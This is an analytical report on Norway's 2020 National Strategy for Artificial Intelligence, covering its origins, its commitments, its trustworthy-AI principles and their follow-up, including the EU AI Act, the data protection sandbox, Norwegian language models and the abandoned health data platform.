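# Norway's 2020 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and its follow-up

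## What is the 2020 strategy, and how did it come about?

Norway's government published its first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) on 14 January 2020. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (*Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*), from the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation, is 66 pages long in English. It describes how the government wanted companies, public agencies and universities to develop and use AI, and lists what the state would do to help. Nikolai Astrup, Minister of Digitalisation in Erna Solberg's coalition government, led the work. When the present government announced a replacement for the first half of 2027, Jørgenrud (2026) pointed out in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that the 2020 strategy came out almost three years before ChatGPT.

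A Norwegian government strategy states policy. It is not a white paper (Meld. St.), the kind of report that the government submits to the Storting, the parliament, for debate. Nor is it a law or a budget, because only the Storting can pass laws and vote money. The government wanted new rules to speed up broadband construction, for example, but in the strategy it could only promise to present a bill, which the Storting then had to pass. Stortinget's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020* (2024), a table in which the government accounted for its promises, lists the resulting act under the date 7 May 2020. In the *Foreword*, Astrup wrote that he hoped the strategy could serve as "a framework" for public and private bodies that develop and use AI.

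### The run-up

Other countries acted on AI before Norway did. The Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises the Storting and the government on new technology, complained that Norway's long-term plan for research and higher education treated AI mainly as an example of digitalisation, while the European Commission wanted to raise its AI funding by €1.5 billion by 2020. "We are far behind other countries," said the board's director, Tore Tennøe, though he thought Norway could at least learn from those ahead of it. He wanted the country to concentrate on health, public services, sustainable energy and clean oceans, where it had good data and large social needs.

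By the time Tennøe said this, the new minister had already announced that a strategy was coming. *Nasjonal AI-strategi* (Dalsmo, 2020), a talk by an executive at the research institute SINTEF, gives the sequence of events. In October 2018 Solberg was not worried about how things were going. On 7 December 2018 Norway joined a European initiative on AI. NHO, the main employers' confederation, called for a national strategy, probably that same month (Dalsmo's slide dates the call to 13 December 2019, but lists it between events of December 2018 and January 2019). Astrup took office on 22 January 2019, when Solberg enlarged her coalition, and announced the strategy at the Lerchendal conference on 5 February.

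On 8 February, the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation then issued a press release, *Norwegian government to introduce a national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2019), in which Astrup asked companies, public bodies, academia and NGOs for input. The ministry planned to finish the strategy that year and listed its topics: expertise and research, adoption in working life and the public sector, commercial use, enabling technologies such as 5G and high-performance computing, and ethics, data protection and security. The finished strategy's table of contents is close to that list, and the clearest addition is a chapter on language resources in Norwegian and Sami. The consultation therefore seems to have filled in the ministry's existing outline more than it changed it.

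Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet held a series of open meetings and took written submissions, according to its autumn 2019 memo, *Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*. Astrup collected some of the input on visits. In *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), slides prepared for one such visit, the AI researcher Goodwin asked for easier access to anonymised public data and more flexible research funding. Goodwin also suggested a large European computing centre that might make Norway for AI what CERN is for physics. The science faculty at Universitetet i Oslo wrote to Astrup on 31 March, the day before he visited the opening of NORA, a network of Norwegian AI researchers (*Første innspill til strategien for kunstig intelligens*, 2019).

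In the summer, the national research ethics committee for science and technology (NENT) welcomed a strategy in its *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019) and stressed that the strategy should address ethics, including research ethics. On 1 August, Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) responded to the government's invitation with its *Innspill til regjeringens arbeid med strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019).

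Abelia's *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, from June 2019, gives the clearest view of the business side. Abelia is the NHO association for knowledge and technology companies, with about 2,300 member firms. It counted around 20 countries that already had AI strategies and warned that Norway could miss large opportunities without one. Abelia argued that Norway was too small to be best at everything, so the strategy should build on existing strengths in energy technology, the ocean and maritime industries, satellites and space, and health technology, and aim for world leadership in those fields. It also asked for better access to public data, a broad review of rules that hinder digitalisation, and public procurement that leaves suppliers room to innovate.

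The final strategy includes measures similar to much of what Abelia proposed, such as the review of rules and the support for innovative procurement. The overlap does not show that Abelia influenced the strategy, because many of the same ideas were already circulating through Digital21, an earlier digitalisation strategy by and for Norwegian businesses, which Abelia itself cited. Abelia got less than it wanted on commitments from other ministries. It had made "clear commitments across ministries" a condition of success, along with clear ownership in Astrup's own ministry, but the strategy's lists of promises do not name a responsible ministry for any item. The government's 2024 status table names one for nearly all of them.

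An interministerial working group was discussing a first draft in the autumn of 2019. A ministry official's slides for Skate, a council of public-sector leaders that advises on digitalisation, gave the remaining timetable (Hafskjold, 2019, *Strategi for kunstig intelligens*). A new draft would go out for comment in November, the minister would tentatively receive the strategy by Christmas, and the launch would follow just after New Year if everything went to plan. The strategy launched roughly on schedule. By 14 January 2020 the Data Protection Authority, the Norwegian regulator for personal data, had issued a statement, which MLex reported the same day in *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020).

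### Outside the EU, inside the EEA

Norway published its strategy two weeks behind its own timetable and about half a year behind the EU's. Norway is not an EU member, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement that extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When the EU adopts a law affecting the single market, these three countries normally add it to the agreement and then to their national law. They have no vote on these laws in the EU's Council or Parliament, so a Norwegian government that wants influence has to seek it early, in the working groups and committees where the Commission prepares its plans.

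Norway did this on AI from the start. Astrup's ministry helped prepare the Commission's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence of December 2018 and sat on the steering group with the Commission and the member states. According to the Board of Technology, the EU strongly encouraged the member states, Norway and Switzerland to produce national strategies "with investment plans" by mid-2019. Norway's strategy has no such plan. It cites many Norwegian sums, but these are funds that the state or private donors had already committed, such as the NOK 125 million for industrial test centres in the 2019 budget.

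The government took its seven principles for responsible AI from the High-Level Expert Group, an independent group that the European Commission had set up. In January 2020 the ministry expected the Commission to propose an AI law based on the group's work within the year. Norwegian organisations that followed the principles would then have begun preparing for rules that were likely to apply to them through the EEA. By September 2024 the EEA countries had begun work on putting the EU's AI Act into national law, and Norway was an observer on the EU's AI Board.

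### What the document covers

The strategy has five parts, summarised in *Regjeringens KI-strategi* (Hafskjold, 2020), a talk given two months after the launch. Part one explains what AI is. Part two covers the groundwork: data, language resources, regulation, networks and computing power. Part three covers research, higher education and skills, and part four covers innovation in business and the public sector. Part five, on trustworthy AI, contains the seven principles and a chapter on security. Boxes throughout the text describe Norwegian cases, which give a fair idea of what the ministry had in mind. In one, the State Educational Loan Fund checked the residence claims of 25,000 students in 2018, with 15,000 selected by machine learning and 10,000 at random. The machine-learning selection was twice as effective at finding students who had not documented their claims.

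The government again took its definition of AI from the High-Level Expert Group. Under this definition, AI systems perceive their physical or digital surroundings, process and interpret information, and decide on the best action to reach a given goal. Some can also adapt by analysing the effects of their earlier actions. The working group had settled on the European definition by April 2019, when the transport ministry showed a longer wording of it in a presentation (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2019). In that version, the system chooses its actions "according to pre-defined parameters", a phrase that the 2020 strategy leaves out.

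The strategy's broad definition of AI covers machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data, as well as planning, search and parts of robotics. It also includes some systems that only follow rules of the type "if x happens, then do y", depending on factors such as how complex the rules are. This matters because all the automated case-handling systems in the Norwegian public sector at the time were rule-based, and the government promised transparency requirements for new public systems that use AI. The definition doesn't make clear which rule-based systems those requirements would cover.

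The ministry also distinguished "narrow" AI, for single tasks such as image recognition, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which resembles human intelligence. Its definition covers both, but it wrote that AGI was still "a long way" off and that progress in many narrow fields would not necessarily bring it closer. The strategy therefore deals with the risks of narrow systems: biased data, opaque decisions, unclear responsibility and loss of privacy. It briefly mentions text generation as part of virtual assistants. The government has since changed its view of what it needs to prepare for. In *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026), Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the ministry now in charge of AI, announced a fast-working expert group on AI and Norway's fundamental security interests. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI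 under lupen*, reported the same day that the government takes even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from bioweapons to technology that slips entirely out of control.

The strategy covers the civilian sector, both private and public, and excludes defence. It has no end date because, according to the Norwegian Government's *Introduction and summary*, AI changes too constantly for a fixed period. The *Introduction and summary* says the strategy would need adjustment and evaluation "at appropriate intervals", but does not specify an interval or name anyone to do the evaluating.

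The government named as priority areas fields where Norway has "distinct advantages, such as health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy and mobility". Four of the five match Tennøe's list, and three are close to Abelia's. But the priorities vary between chapters. The innovation chapter adds oil and gas to the strong fields and leaves out mobility. The research priorities come from the long-term plan that the Board of Technology had criticised, and they include the environment and civil protection. A research group or company could therefore find its field listed as a priority in one chapter but not in another.

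### Fifty-one commitments

The strategy's concrete promises are in ten lists headed "The Government will", one at the end of each main chapter. There are 6 items on data, 5 on language, 6 on regulation, 7 on infrastructure, 6 on research and higher education, 4 on skills, 4 on business, 4 on the public sector, 7 on ethics and 2 on security. The total of 51 matches the number in the government's 2024 status table. None of the lists includes a sum of money or a deadline.

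What the items commit the government to depends a good deal on the verb.

| Opening verb | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| establish | 8 | a regulatory sandbox for data protection, where organisations test new technology with guidance from the regulator |
| present | 6 | a white paper on language |
| consider | 6 | further participation in EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership |
| encourage | 3 | industry bodies to create their own standards or labelling schemes |

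The other 28 items open with verbs such as "develop", "facilitate", "support" and "promote". An outsider can check whether the government established a sandbox or presented a white paper, but the government can keep a promise to "consider" joining a programme even if it then declines. It commits itself even less when it promises to "be receptive to" requests for more sandboxes and to "expect" supervisory authorities to have the competence and legal powers to oversee AI. Those authorities depend on the government and the Storting for both.

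The count of 51 is a poor measure of how much the strategy added, because even the measures with firm verbs were not all new. At least three of the eight things that the government would "establish" came from earlier documents. The digital strategy for the public sector already included the resource centre for data sharing and the programme to bring start-ups and public agencies together, and a white paper on consumers had announced the cooperation forum for consumer, competition and data protection authorities. The ministry did not hide this, and asked readers to see the strategy in connection with the government's other work on digitalisation, administrative law, business support, skills and health data.

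The limits of the strategy's format are clearest in the items that depended on bodies outside the government's direct control. One item encouraged universities and colleges to consider how privacy and ethics could have a central place in AI degrees. In September 2024 the government still listed it as ongoing, commenting that the item was mainly an encouragement and could not be used to dictate how the institutions arrange their teaching.

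## What does the strategy mean by trustworthy AI, and how was that put into practice?

The strategy takes its idea of trustworthy AI from the High-Level Expert Group, which presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019 after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, meaning that it follows the applicable laws, respects ethical principles and values, and works reliably in its technical and social surroundings. The government borrowed more on ethics than on any other subject, and all three of the strategy's promises to "encourage" something concern ethics.

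The expert group based its guidelines on four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), derived seven requirements from them, and added a list of questions for checking whether a system meets the requirements. The Norwegian government adopted the seven requirements, renamed them "principles" and left out the rest. The expert group was still testing its list of questions when the strategy came out, and finished it in July 2020. The strategy therefore described what AI should be like but gave Norwegian agencies and companies no procedure for checking whether their systems fit that description.

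### The seven principles

The strategy's last chapter, *5 Trustworthy AI*, covers each of the seven principles in one to five sentences, while the expert group used several pages for all seven. Much of the difference is simple shortening, but the Norwegian government also changed the content in places, often by dropping a qualification.

The first principle is respect for human autonomy and control. AI must strengthen people's freedoms and rights, and people must take part in the decision process at every stage. They must also have the right not to be subject to automated processing when the decision affects them significantly. The expert group had limited this right to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, as does the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The strategy omits that word, which would let people refuse automated processing even where an official makes the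 final decision.

The expert group also described three degrees of human oversight: a person who can intervene in every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), a person who helps design the system and monitors it, and a person who decides whether and when to use it. The group thought that intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, yet this is the only degree that the Norwegian text mentions. This seems inconsistent with the strategy's own chapter on regulation, in the Norwegian Government's *2 A good basis for AI*, which calls for rules that make fully automated case handling easier.

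AI systems must also be safe and technically robust, so that they behave as intended and give accurate, reliable and reproducible results. The expert group also wanted a fallback plan, such as handing control to a human operator when a system has problems. The Norwegian principle does not include this requirement. The government covered deliberate attacks in its chapter on security, where it pointed out that an AI system has the weaknesses of the sensors, networks and software it uses, as well as new ones of its own.

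The privacy principle is a single sentence requiring compliance with data protection law, which was already compulsory. It extends the requirement from personal data to data "that affects humans", but the GDPR applies only to personal data, and the government did not explain how an organisation would apply it to other data. The expert group's version also covered data quality and who may access data. The government discussed quality elsewhere in the chapter, with the example of an algorithm trained only on pictures of dogs playing with balls, which may fail to detect a dog when there is no ball.

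The Norwegian strategy goes further on transparency than the expert group's text, on which it drew. The expert group wanted people to be able to demand an explanation when a system has a significant impact on their lives. The government promised people, companies and other legal persons insight into any decision that affects them. Under the strategy, AI systems must not pretend to be human, and people have a right to know when they are dealing with one. The government left out the expert group's provision that people should be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it.

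The principle on inclusion, diversity and equal treatment is mostly about biased data. Developers should, if possible, remove discriminatory bias when they collect the data, and organisations can set up checks to analyse and correct the system's decisions later. The principle omits two of the expert group's demands, access for people with disabilities and consultation with the people a system affects.

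The sixth principle is that AI must benefit society and the environment. The government ruled out any harm to democracy, institutions or society as a whole, a standard that few technologies could meet. The expert group asked developers to monitor and carefully consider such effects, which organisations can do.

Finally, accountability requires mechanisms that make someone answerable for a system and its results, before and after it goes into use. The government wrote that all AI systems must be auditable, while the expert group asked for independent audits where a system affects fundamental rights or safety. The expert group also wanted accessible redress for people whom a system has unjustly harmed, but the government asked only for a way to report the harm. For someone who has wrongly lost a benefit, this omission matters most, although Norwegian administrative law already lets people appeal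 individual decisions by public agencies.

### When the principles conflict

The government expected that organisations would sometimes struggle to satisfy all seven principles at once. Its rule for such cases comes almost word for word from the expert group. An organisation must weigh the principles against each other methodically, then explain and document the trade-off it chooses. If it cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in its current form.

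The words "in its current form" allow for a redesign. If an agency wants to use a deep neural network for its accuracy but cannot explain the results, it could switch to a simpler model that makes slightly more mistakes but whose workings an official can follow. The Norwegian Government suggested looking for alternatives to deep learning where explanations are important.

The government did not say who decides what is ethically acceptable or who should read the documentation, so how strict the rule is depends on who applies it. It also left out two safeguards that are in the guidelines. The first makes whoever chose the trade-off accountable for it and requires them to keep reviewing it, and the second rules out trading off some rights, such as human dignity. In practice, the developer would decide whether its own trade-offs were acceptable. The documentation is still useful because an auditor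 or a court can ask for it later.

The government itself described some of the conflicts. Machine learning needs a lot of data, while data protection law lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation). The government advised organisations to start with a large enough relevant sample, instead of gathering as much data as possible, and to consider anonymised data, synthetic data or encryption. This is sensible, but developers often cannot tell how much data is enough until they have trained a model on it.

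Public agencies face a further restriction because they often collect data under a statute for a fixed purpose, and they may not reuse it for AI unless a statute allows that too. The Norwegian Government wanted to give them more freedom to reuse data. It also argued that compulsory registers are fairer, because datasets that depend on consent are usually incomplete or skewed, which may distort any analysis of them. A model trained only on data from people who consented may work worse for those who refused. The strategy's principles of privacy and equal treatment conflict here, and it does not rank them.

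Opaque models are a harder problem for the state than for a company, because the Public Administration Act requires agencies to give grounds for all decisions affecting individuals. The rule-based systems in use in 2020 could meet this duty because programmers had written the regulations into them, so an agency could point to the rule that produced a result. A model that has learned patterns from old cases contains no rule to point to. The government therefore wanted transparent and explainable systems, whose judgement had to be "at least as sound and as trustworthy as the human discretion" they replaced.

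The strategy put some hope in "explainable AI", methods that work out which data mattered for a result and how much. It is doubtful that these methods would satisfy the act, because a citizen also needs to know which legal rule applied and which facts met it. The commission that drafted a new Public Administration Act in 2019 made the more practical proposal that agencies should document the legal content of their automated systems and normally make it public. Most of its members also wanted fully automated decisions to have a basis in regulations, except those with little impact on the individual.

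### Trust as a competitive advantage

The government thought its restrictions could help Norway compete. It listed high public trust first among Norway's strengths in AI. In the foreword to the strategy from the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation, Astrup acknowledged that the United States and China had come far with consumer applications. He wrote that Norway's strength lay in its digitalised industry and public sector, and that leading the way in trustworthy AI might prove "a key advantage" in global competition.

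This is a fairly convincing argument about Norway itself. People who trust public agencies are more willing to let them keep detailed registers over decades and to accept services that use them. An agency that misuses AI puts that trust at risk for all the others.

The claim about global competition is weaker, because the government offered no evidence that foreign customers prefer trustworthy AI or would pay more for it. Its closest evidence was a Consumers International survey, in which people liked what AI did for them but were unsure how their data was used and by whom. Norway had also taken its principles from a European group whose work the government expected to become EU law. Companies across the EEA would then have to meet much the same standard, so a Norwegian company could hardly stand out by meeting it.

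### The loan fund's residence checks

The State Educational Loan Fund's 2018 checks on where students live are a good test of the principles, because they could lead to accusations against students. Students who live away from their parents can have part of their loan turned into a grant, so the fund asks some of them to document where they live. That year, its machine-learning model was twice as effective as random selection at finding students without documentation.

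The ministry did not give the rates behind "twice as effective". As an invented example, suppose that 5 per cent of the randomly chosen students failed to document their address.

| Group | Students checked | Without documentation | With papers in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Picked by the model | 15,000 | 1,500 | 13,500 |

The fund would have found 2,000 students in all, compared with 1,250 if it had picked all 25,000 at random. That 60 per cent gain is the same whatever the true rate, but at this rate, nine in ten of the students the model picked would have done nothing wrong. A missing document also does not prove that a student lied, since some may have lost a lease or overlooked a letter.

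How much this matters depends on what happens to the students the model picks. The model decided only whom to check, and a request for papers is a small burden. On that reading, the project does reasonably well on human control. It does very well on robustness, because the fund can use the random group to measure the model's real accuracy and could detect a decline by repeating the exercise. Many organisations that use AI for control purposes have no such comparison.

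The fund could also have used the random group to check for equal treatment, by comparing how often the model picked students of a given age, sex or background with how often students in that group lacked documents. If the model picked one group far more often than the random results justified, it would be discriminating. The ministry reported no such comparison. It also did not say which data the model used or whether students could find out why they had been selected, so an outsider cannot judge the project on privacy or transparency.

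One page earlier, the ministry had said that an agency should examine the rule of law, protection against self-incrimination, and the risk of false positives and the hardship they cause before it uses AI for control. The risk and effects of false positives belong in the data protection impact assessment, an analysis of risks to individuals that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The loan fund may well have made such an assessment, but the strategy presents the project as a success based only on its hit rate.

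### The sandbox, guidance and supervision

The government's most concrete measure for putting the principles into practice was a regulatory sandbox for data protection, run by the Data Protection Authority. The government thought a single sandbox for all AI made little sense, because AI systems serve too many purposes and fall under too many regulators. Changes in the law had already allowed Norway to set up test schemes for self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships, and the financial regulator had opened a sandbox for financial technology in December 2019.

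The data protection sandbox was modelled on one run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The ICO had invited applications and chosen ten organisations, which received free advice from its staff. One of them, Heathrow Airport, wanted to know whether it could use facial recognition at check-in and security. Another, the company TrustElevate, was developing a model to check the ages of children on social media. The ICO could also give participants some assurance against enforcement action while they developed and tested their systems.

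The Norwegian Government hoped that companies would get lawful products to market faster. It also hoped that the regulator would spot risks early and use what it learned to write guidance for others. In the Norwegian version, organisations apply with a project and the Data Protection Authority selects a few. Its staff then work through the legal questions with each participant over some months and publish a report. Participants must still comply with the GDPR.

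The first four projects began in 2021. One came from NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave so that its advisers could see who needed a follow-up meeting. The Data Protection Authority and NAV concluded that NAV could lawfully use such a prediction to support an adviser's decision. They were much less certain that it could use personal data to train the model. The government had described this problem with reusing data in 2020, and closing such a gap in the law is beyond the powers of a regulator, which can only explain it. The other three projects concerned pupils' learning data, health data and security training for employees.

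Guidance for public bodies was meant to encourage them to use AI as well as to help them use it responsibly. A 2019 survey by Heather Broomfield and Lisa Reutter had found that many agencies were still planning or testing AI, and that more than half regarded organisational culture, legal questions, and data protection and security as major challenges. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation worried that unsure agencies would become "unduly reticent" and miss chances to improve their services. It therefore asked the Digitalisation Agency to work with the Data Protection Authority on guidance for responsible use. The Digitalisation Agency later published such guidance online and added advice on generative AI, which produces text and images.

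The government expected supervisory authorities to check compliance with the principles in their own fields, but these authorities can only enforce the law. The Data Protection Authority can fine an organisation that breaks the GDPR, and the Medicines Agency could act against unsafe software in medical equipment, but neither could punish a company because its AI failed to benefit society. A planned forum would help the consumer, competition and data protection authorities deal with matters that concern more than one of them, such as personalised prices and manipulative marketing, but it would not give them new powers.

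In research, by contrast, a Norwegian statute already required researchers and their institutions to follow recognised ethical standards. The research ethics committee NENT had also recently proposed nine principles for AI research, which include some duties that the seven principles lack, such as acknowledging uncertainty and promoting equal access to data.

### From principles to law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made several of the principles binding. Its articles require high-risk systems, such as those used in health, education and recruitment, to have human oversight, good data management, documentation, accuracy and robustness. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, still describe the expert group's seven principles as non-binding, and benefit to the environment remains largely voluntary. The loan fund's model might well count as high-risk today, because the act's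 list includes systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

Norway has not yet adopted these rules. The government consulted on a draft act in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026. It now aims to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on negotiations with the EU about including the act in the EEA agreement, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The EU has since amended its act, with changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, the Slovenian regulator AKOS announced. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, lifts and toys, according to the Danish business confederation Dansk Industri's summary, *AI-omnibus*. The Norwegian government opened a consultation on these changes on 30 October, Teige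 (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*. Until the rules are adopted, existing Norwegian law on data protection, crime and copyright applies to AI, and Norwegian companies must follow the EU's act if their systems are for use in the EU. People in the EU have had a legal right to know when they are talking to a chatbot since 2 August 2026, but this rule does not yet apply in Norway, which adopted the same idea as a principle in January 2020.

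## What did it promise on data, skills and research, and what was delivered?

The government made 21 of its 51 promises on data, language, skills and research. The health analysis platform, listed under regulation, and supercomputing, listed under infrastructure, also belong with them. The results range from a white paper delivered on time to the health platform, which the government scrapped. The outcomes of a few promises have not been checked, so those promises may have produced results.

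### Sharing data

The rules for sharing depended on who held the data. No law obliged public bodies to open theirs, but since 2012 the Digitalisation Circular, the government's IT instructions to its agencies, had required them to make data machine-readable whenever they built or upgraded a system. The government also applied a "once only" principle, under which citizens and companies should not have to give the same information to several public bodies. For this to work, officials need to know what other agencies already hold, so the Digitalisation Agency and the Brønnøysund Register Centre had set up a National Data Directory that listed public datasets and the terms for sharing them.

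Publicly funded researchers had to keep their data "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". The research community itself would decide what to archive, because maintaining everything for the same length of time would be too expensive.

The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation adapted its principles for sharing company-owned data from a Dutch policy paper. Sharing should preferably be voluntary. The state could help where companies saw no value in sharing but the public would benefit, and it could compel them if necessary, for example in the public interest. Individuals and businesses should keep control of their own data throughout. The ministry's best example of voluntary sharing was Diskos, a repository that the petroleum authorities and oil companies set up in 1995. The companies store exploration data together but compete in interpreting them.

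Diskos works because every member gets something back for sharing data. A company that would only give away an advantage has no such reason to share, and the ministry admitted that voluntary sharing could be hard to achieve. As a customer and issuer of licences, the state had some leverage to demand data, but agencies had seldom used it, and in 2020 the government promised only to consider doing so.

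The government went further in the white paper it had promised, the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Data as a resource*, which it approved on 26 March 2021. Data that companies generate on commission from the public sector, or under a public permit or licence, should now "in principle be deemed a public good", a wording that leaves room for exceptions. The white paper also extended the rule on openness from research data to all data, though public bodies could still charge for theirs.

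The ministry had an economic reason for the firmer line. It estimated that Norway's data economy created NOK 150 billion in value a year and accounted for 100,000 jobs, and that both figures could double by 2030. Yet Norway had fallen from 9th place in the EU's open data survey in 2017 to 29th in 2020. Other countries may have improved faster, so the lower rank does not prove that Norway shared less data. Still, the 2020 strategy had listed high-quality registers among Norway's main advantages in AI, and start-ups could benefit from those registers only if they were able to use them.

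The white paper lists the promised resource centre for data sharing among the national measures, along with the data directory. This report does not assess what the centre has achieved since or whether companies now share more data.

### Language data and language models

Developers need large amounts of Norwegian text and speech to make AI work in Norwegian. The National Library collects both in Språkbanken ("the language bank"). In 2020 Språkbanken didn't have enough material from fields such as medicine, IT and transport, or enough recordings to cover the dialects. The government thought public agencies had more useful text than they realised, and promised to recommend that they deposit it. It also promised to write standard contract clauses giving agencies the rights to the language resources from translations they pay for. A text in two languages is useful for training machine translation,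 but an agency can only pass it on if it holds the rights.

The government later went beyond these promises on data and commissioned the National Library to develop language models in Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, and in the Sami languages. On 10 August 2026 the library launched the first models trained on copyrighted text from Norwegian newspapers, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The newspapers receive NOK 45 million in compensation, according to *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) by Mediebedriftene, the media employers' association. Anyone in the public or private sector can use the models for free.

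The August models cover Bokmål and Nynorsk but not Sami, although the ministry had singled out the Sami languages in 2020 as particularly vulnerable. The models, which the library calls Borealis 2.0, build on a base model from Google, as Nygård-Hansen (2026) pointed out in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*. He still called the launch an important step towards Norwegian control of AI. Google's role should matter to a government that wants to be independent of foreign suppliers, though it probably won't matter to an agency that wants good Nynorsk.

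The project may already be over. On 14 October 2026, Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers, accused the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, of abruptly halting it in *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) (roughly, "half done is not well done"). Kopinor is not a neutral observer, because its members have an interest in licence payments. If the government does stop now, the most obvious loss is the Sami part of the commission.

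### The health analysis platform

Norwegian health data are spread over many registers, run by bodies such as the Cancer Registry and the Institute of Public Health. The government promised a single platform where researchers, authorities and companies could combine and analyse these data. Using it would be faster than collecting extracts from each register, and better for privacy, because fewer copies would leave the registers' control.

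The Directorate of eHealth chose to build the platform in Azure, Microsoft's public cloud, on servers in Norway. On 16 July 2020, after the directorate had completed the procurement, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schrems II* that Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which European organisations sent personal data to the United States, was invalid. Organisations could still transfer data on other legal grounds, but only with safeguards that gave it protection equivalent to that under European law. The main obstacle was American surveillance law, which can oblige American companies to hand over even data they store abroad.

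The directorate set out its legal analysis in slides for a board meeting, *Programstyremøte 15. desember 2021* (Direktoratet for e-helse, 2021). It saw little risk that it would itself be responsible for an unlawful transfer to the United States. It worried more about Microsoft's standard contract, which let the company use customer data for its own "business operations", including billing and fighting fraud. A court might treat that as disclosing patients' data to Microsoft. The directorate had accepted this risk in 2020 because it planned technical safeguards to keep the data out of Microsoft's reach. The safeguards did not work as intended, and the directorate could not always keep health data encrypted with its own keys while researchers were analysing them.

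So the directorate paused the work three and a half months before it had planned to put sensitive data on the central data platform, which was already built and tested. The following spring, the directorate compared other options in *Vurdering av alternative løsninger for dataplattform og analysetjenester* (Direktoratet for e-helse). It expected a private cloud at the state's health network to cost considerably more than Azure, and could not say how much of the original plan such a cloud would support. It preferred to reuse the secure analysis services that the universities in Oslo, Trondheim and Bergen already ran. The Trondheim service alone supplied 100 digital laboratories to 40 institutions.

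In its instructions for 2023, the government then told the directorate to wind up the platform and prioritise reusing existing services, according to Direktoratet for e-helse's *Nasjonal e-helseportefølje februar 2023* (2023). The 2020 strategy had already listed one of those services, the University of Oslo's TSD, as a main solution for storing and processing sensitive research data, so researchers ended up with much the same tools they had when the government promised better ones.

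In *200 millioner her og 200 millioner der*, Brean (2023), the editor of the Norwegian medical association's journal, harshly criticised the project. He put its cost at NOK 200 million and noted that a 2018 study for the project had described its profitability as "robust" against the most critical uncertainties. He added that researchers would have had to pay up to ten times more for data than before.

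The government dropped the platform but kept the aim of easier access, and some of the work is in use. Researchers can search for variables from several registers on helsedata.no and apply for data with one form. The new Health Data Service receives the applications and advises applicants, but in 2022 it still could not approve or reject them, because the plan had made that power depend on the data being held on the platform. By 2025 the government was trying to standardise the university route instead, and that autumn the Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) consulted on common criteria for secure analysis rooms.

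### Schools, courses and degrees

On skills, the ministry had two very different forecasts of automation. A 2015 analysis found that 33 per cent of Norwegian jobs would probably be automated within 20 years. In 2018 the OECD put only 6 per cent at risk, the lowest share of any member country, though it expected one job in four to change substantially. The government therefore planned more for workers who would need to learn new skills on the job than for mass unemployment.

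The strategy started with schools, where new curricula due in autumn 2020 would bring programming into mathematics and natural science. The University of Oslo was already training teachers for this. The ministry acknowledged that the change would take a long time to affect working life. Children who started school that autumn are now in their seventh year, but what they have learned about programming has not been checked.

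For adults, the government relied on Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor. More than 230,000 people worldwide had signed up in its first 18 months, and 15 to 20 per cent of them had finished. The government promised a Norwegian version and a campaign, the #AIChallenge, in which employers commit to having their staff complete the course. Astrup's ambitions went beyond the strategy. Four days before presenting it, he said he wanted more than 100,000 Norwegians to complete the course, according to Telenor, the telecoms company where he made the announcement.

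The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) opened the Norwegian version in March 2020, just as the government closed much of the country because of Covid-19. By the beginning of 2022, 12,602 Norwegians had signed up, according to NTNU's *Elements of AI*. If they finished at the same rate as the early international students, about 1,900 to 2,500 completed the course, or roughly 2 per cent of Astrup's target. Reaching the target at that rate would have required at least 500,000 sign-ups, close to a tenth of the population. More people may have joined since, but the target was unrealistic from the start. The two promises in the strategy were easier to keep. The campaign also took place, and NTNU reports three winning companies, including the betting company Norsk Rikstoto.

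The government also promised money for flexible further education, which people could take while working. There is demand for such courses. According to the University of Stavanger's *Over 1,000 applied for new AI course*, 1,123 people applied in autumn 2024 for a new online course on using generative AI. I have not checked whether the 2020 funding schemes had any connection to that course.

Universities design their own degrees, but the government could pay for study places in particular subjects, and since 2015 it had funded room for almost 1,600 more ICT students a year. Specialised AI education was much smaller. The strategy gives these figures:

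| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Master's graduates with a clear AI profile, each year 2016–2019 | over 400 |
| Bachelor's graduates with an AI profile, each year | just over 300 |
| New places in AI, robotics and data science planned from 2020, compared with 2017 | over 350 |

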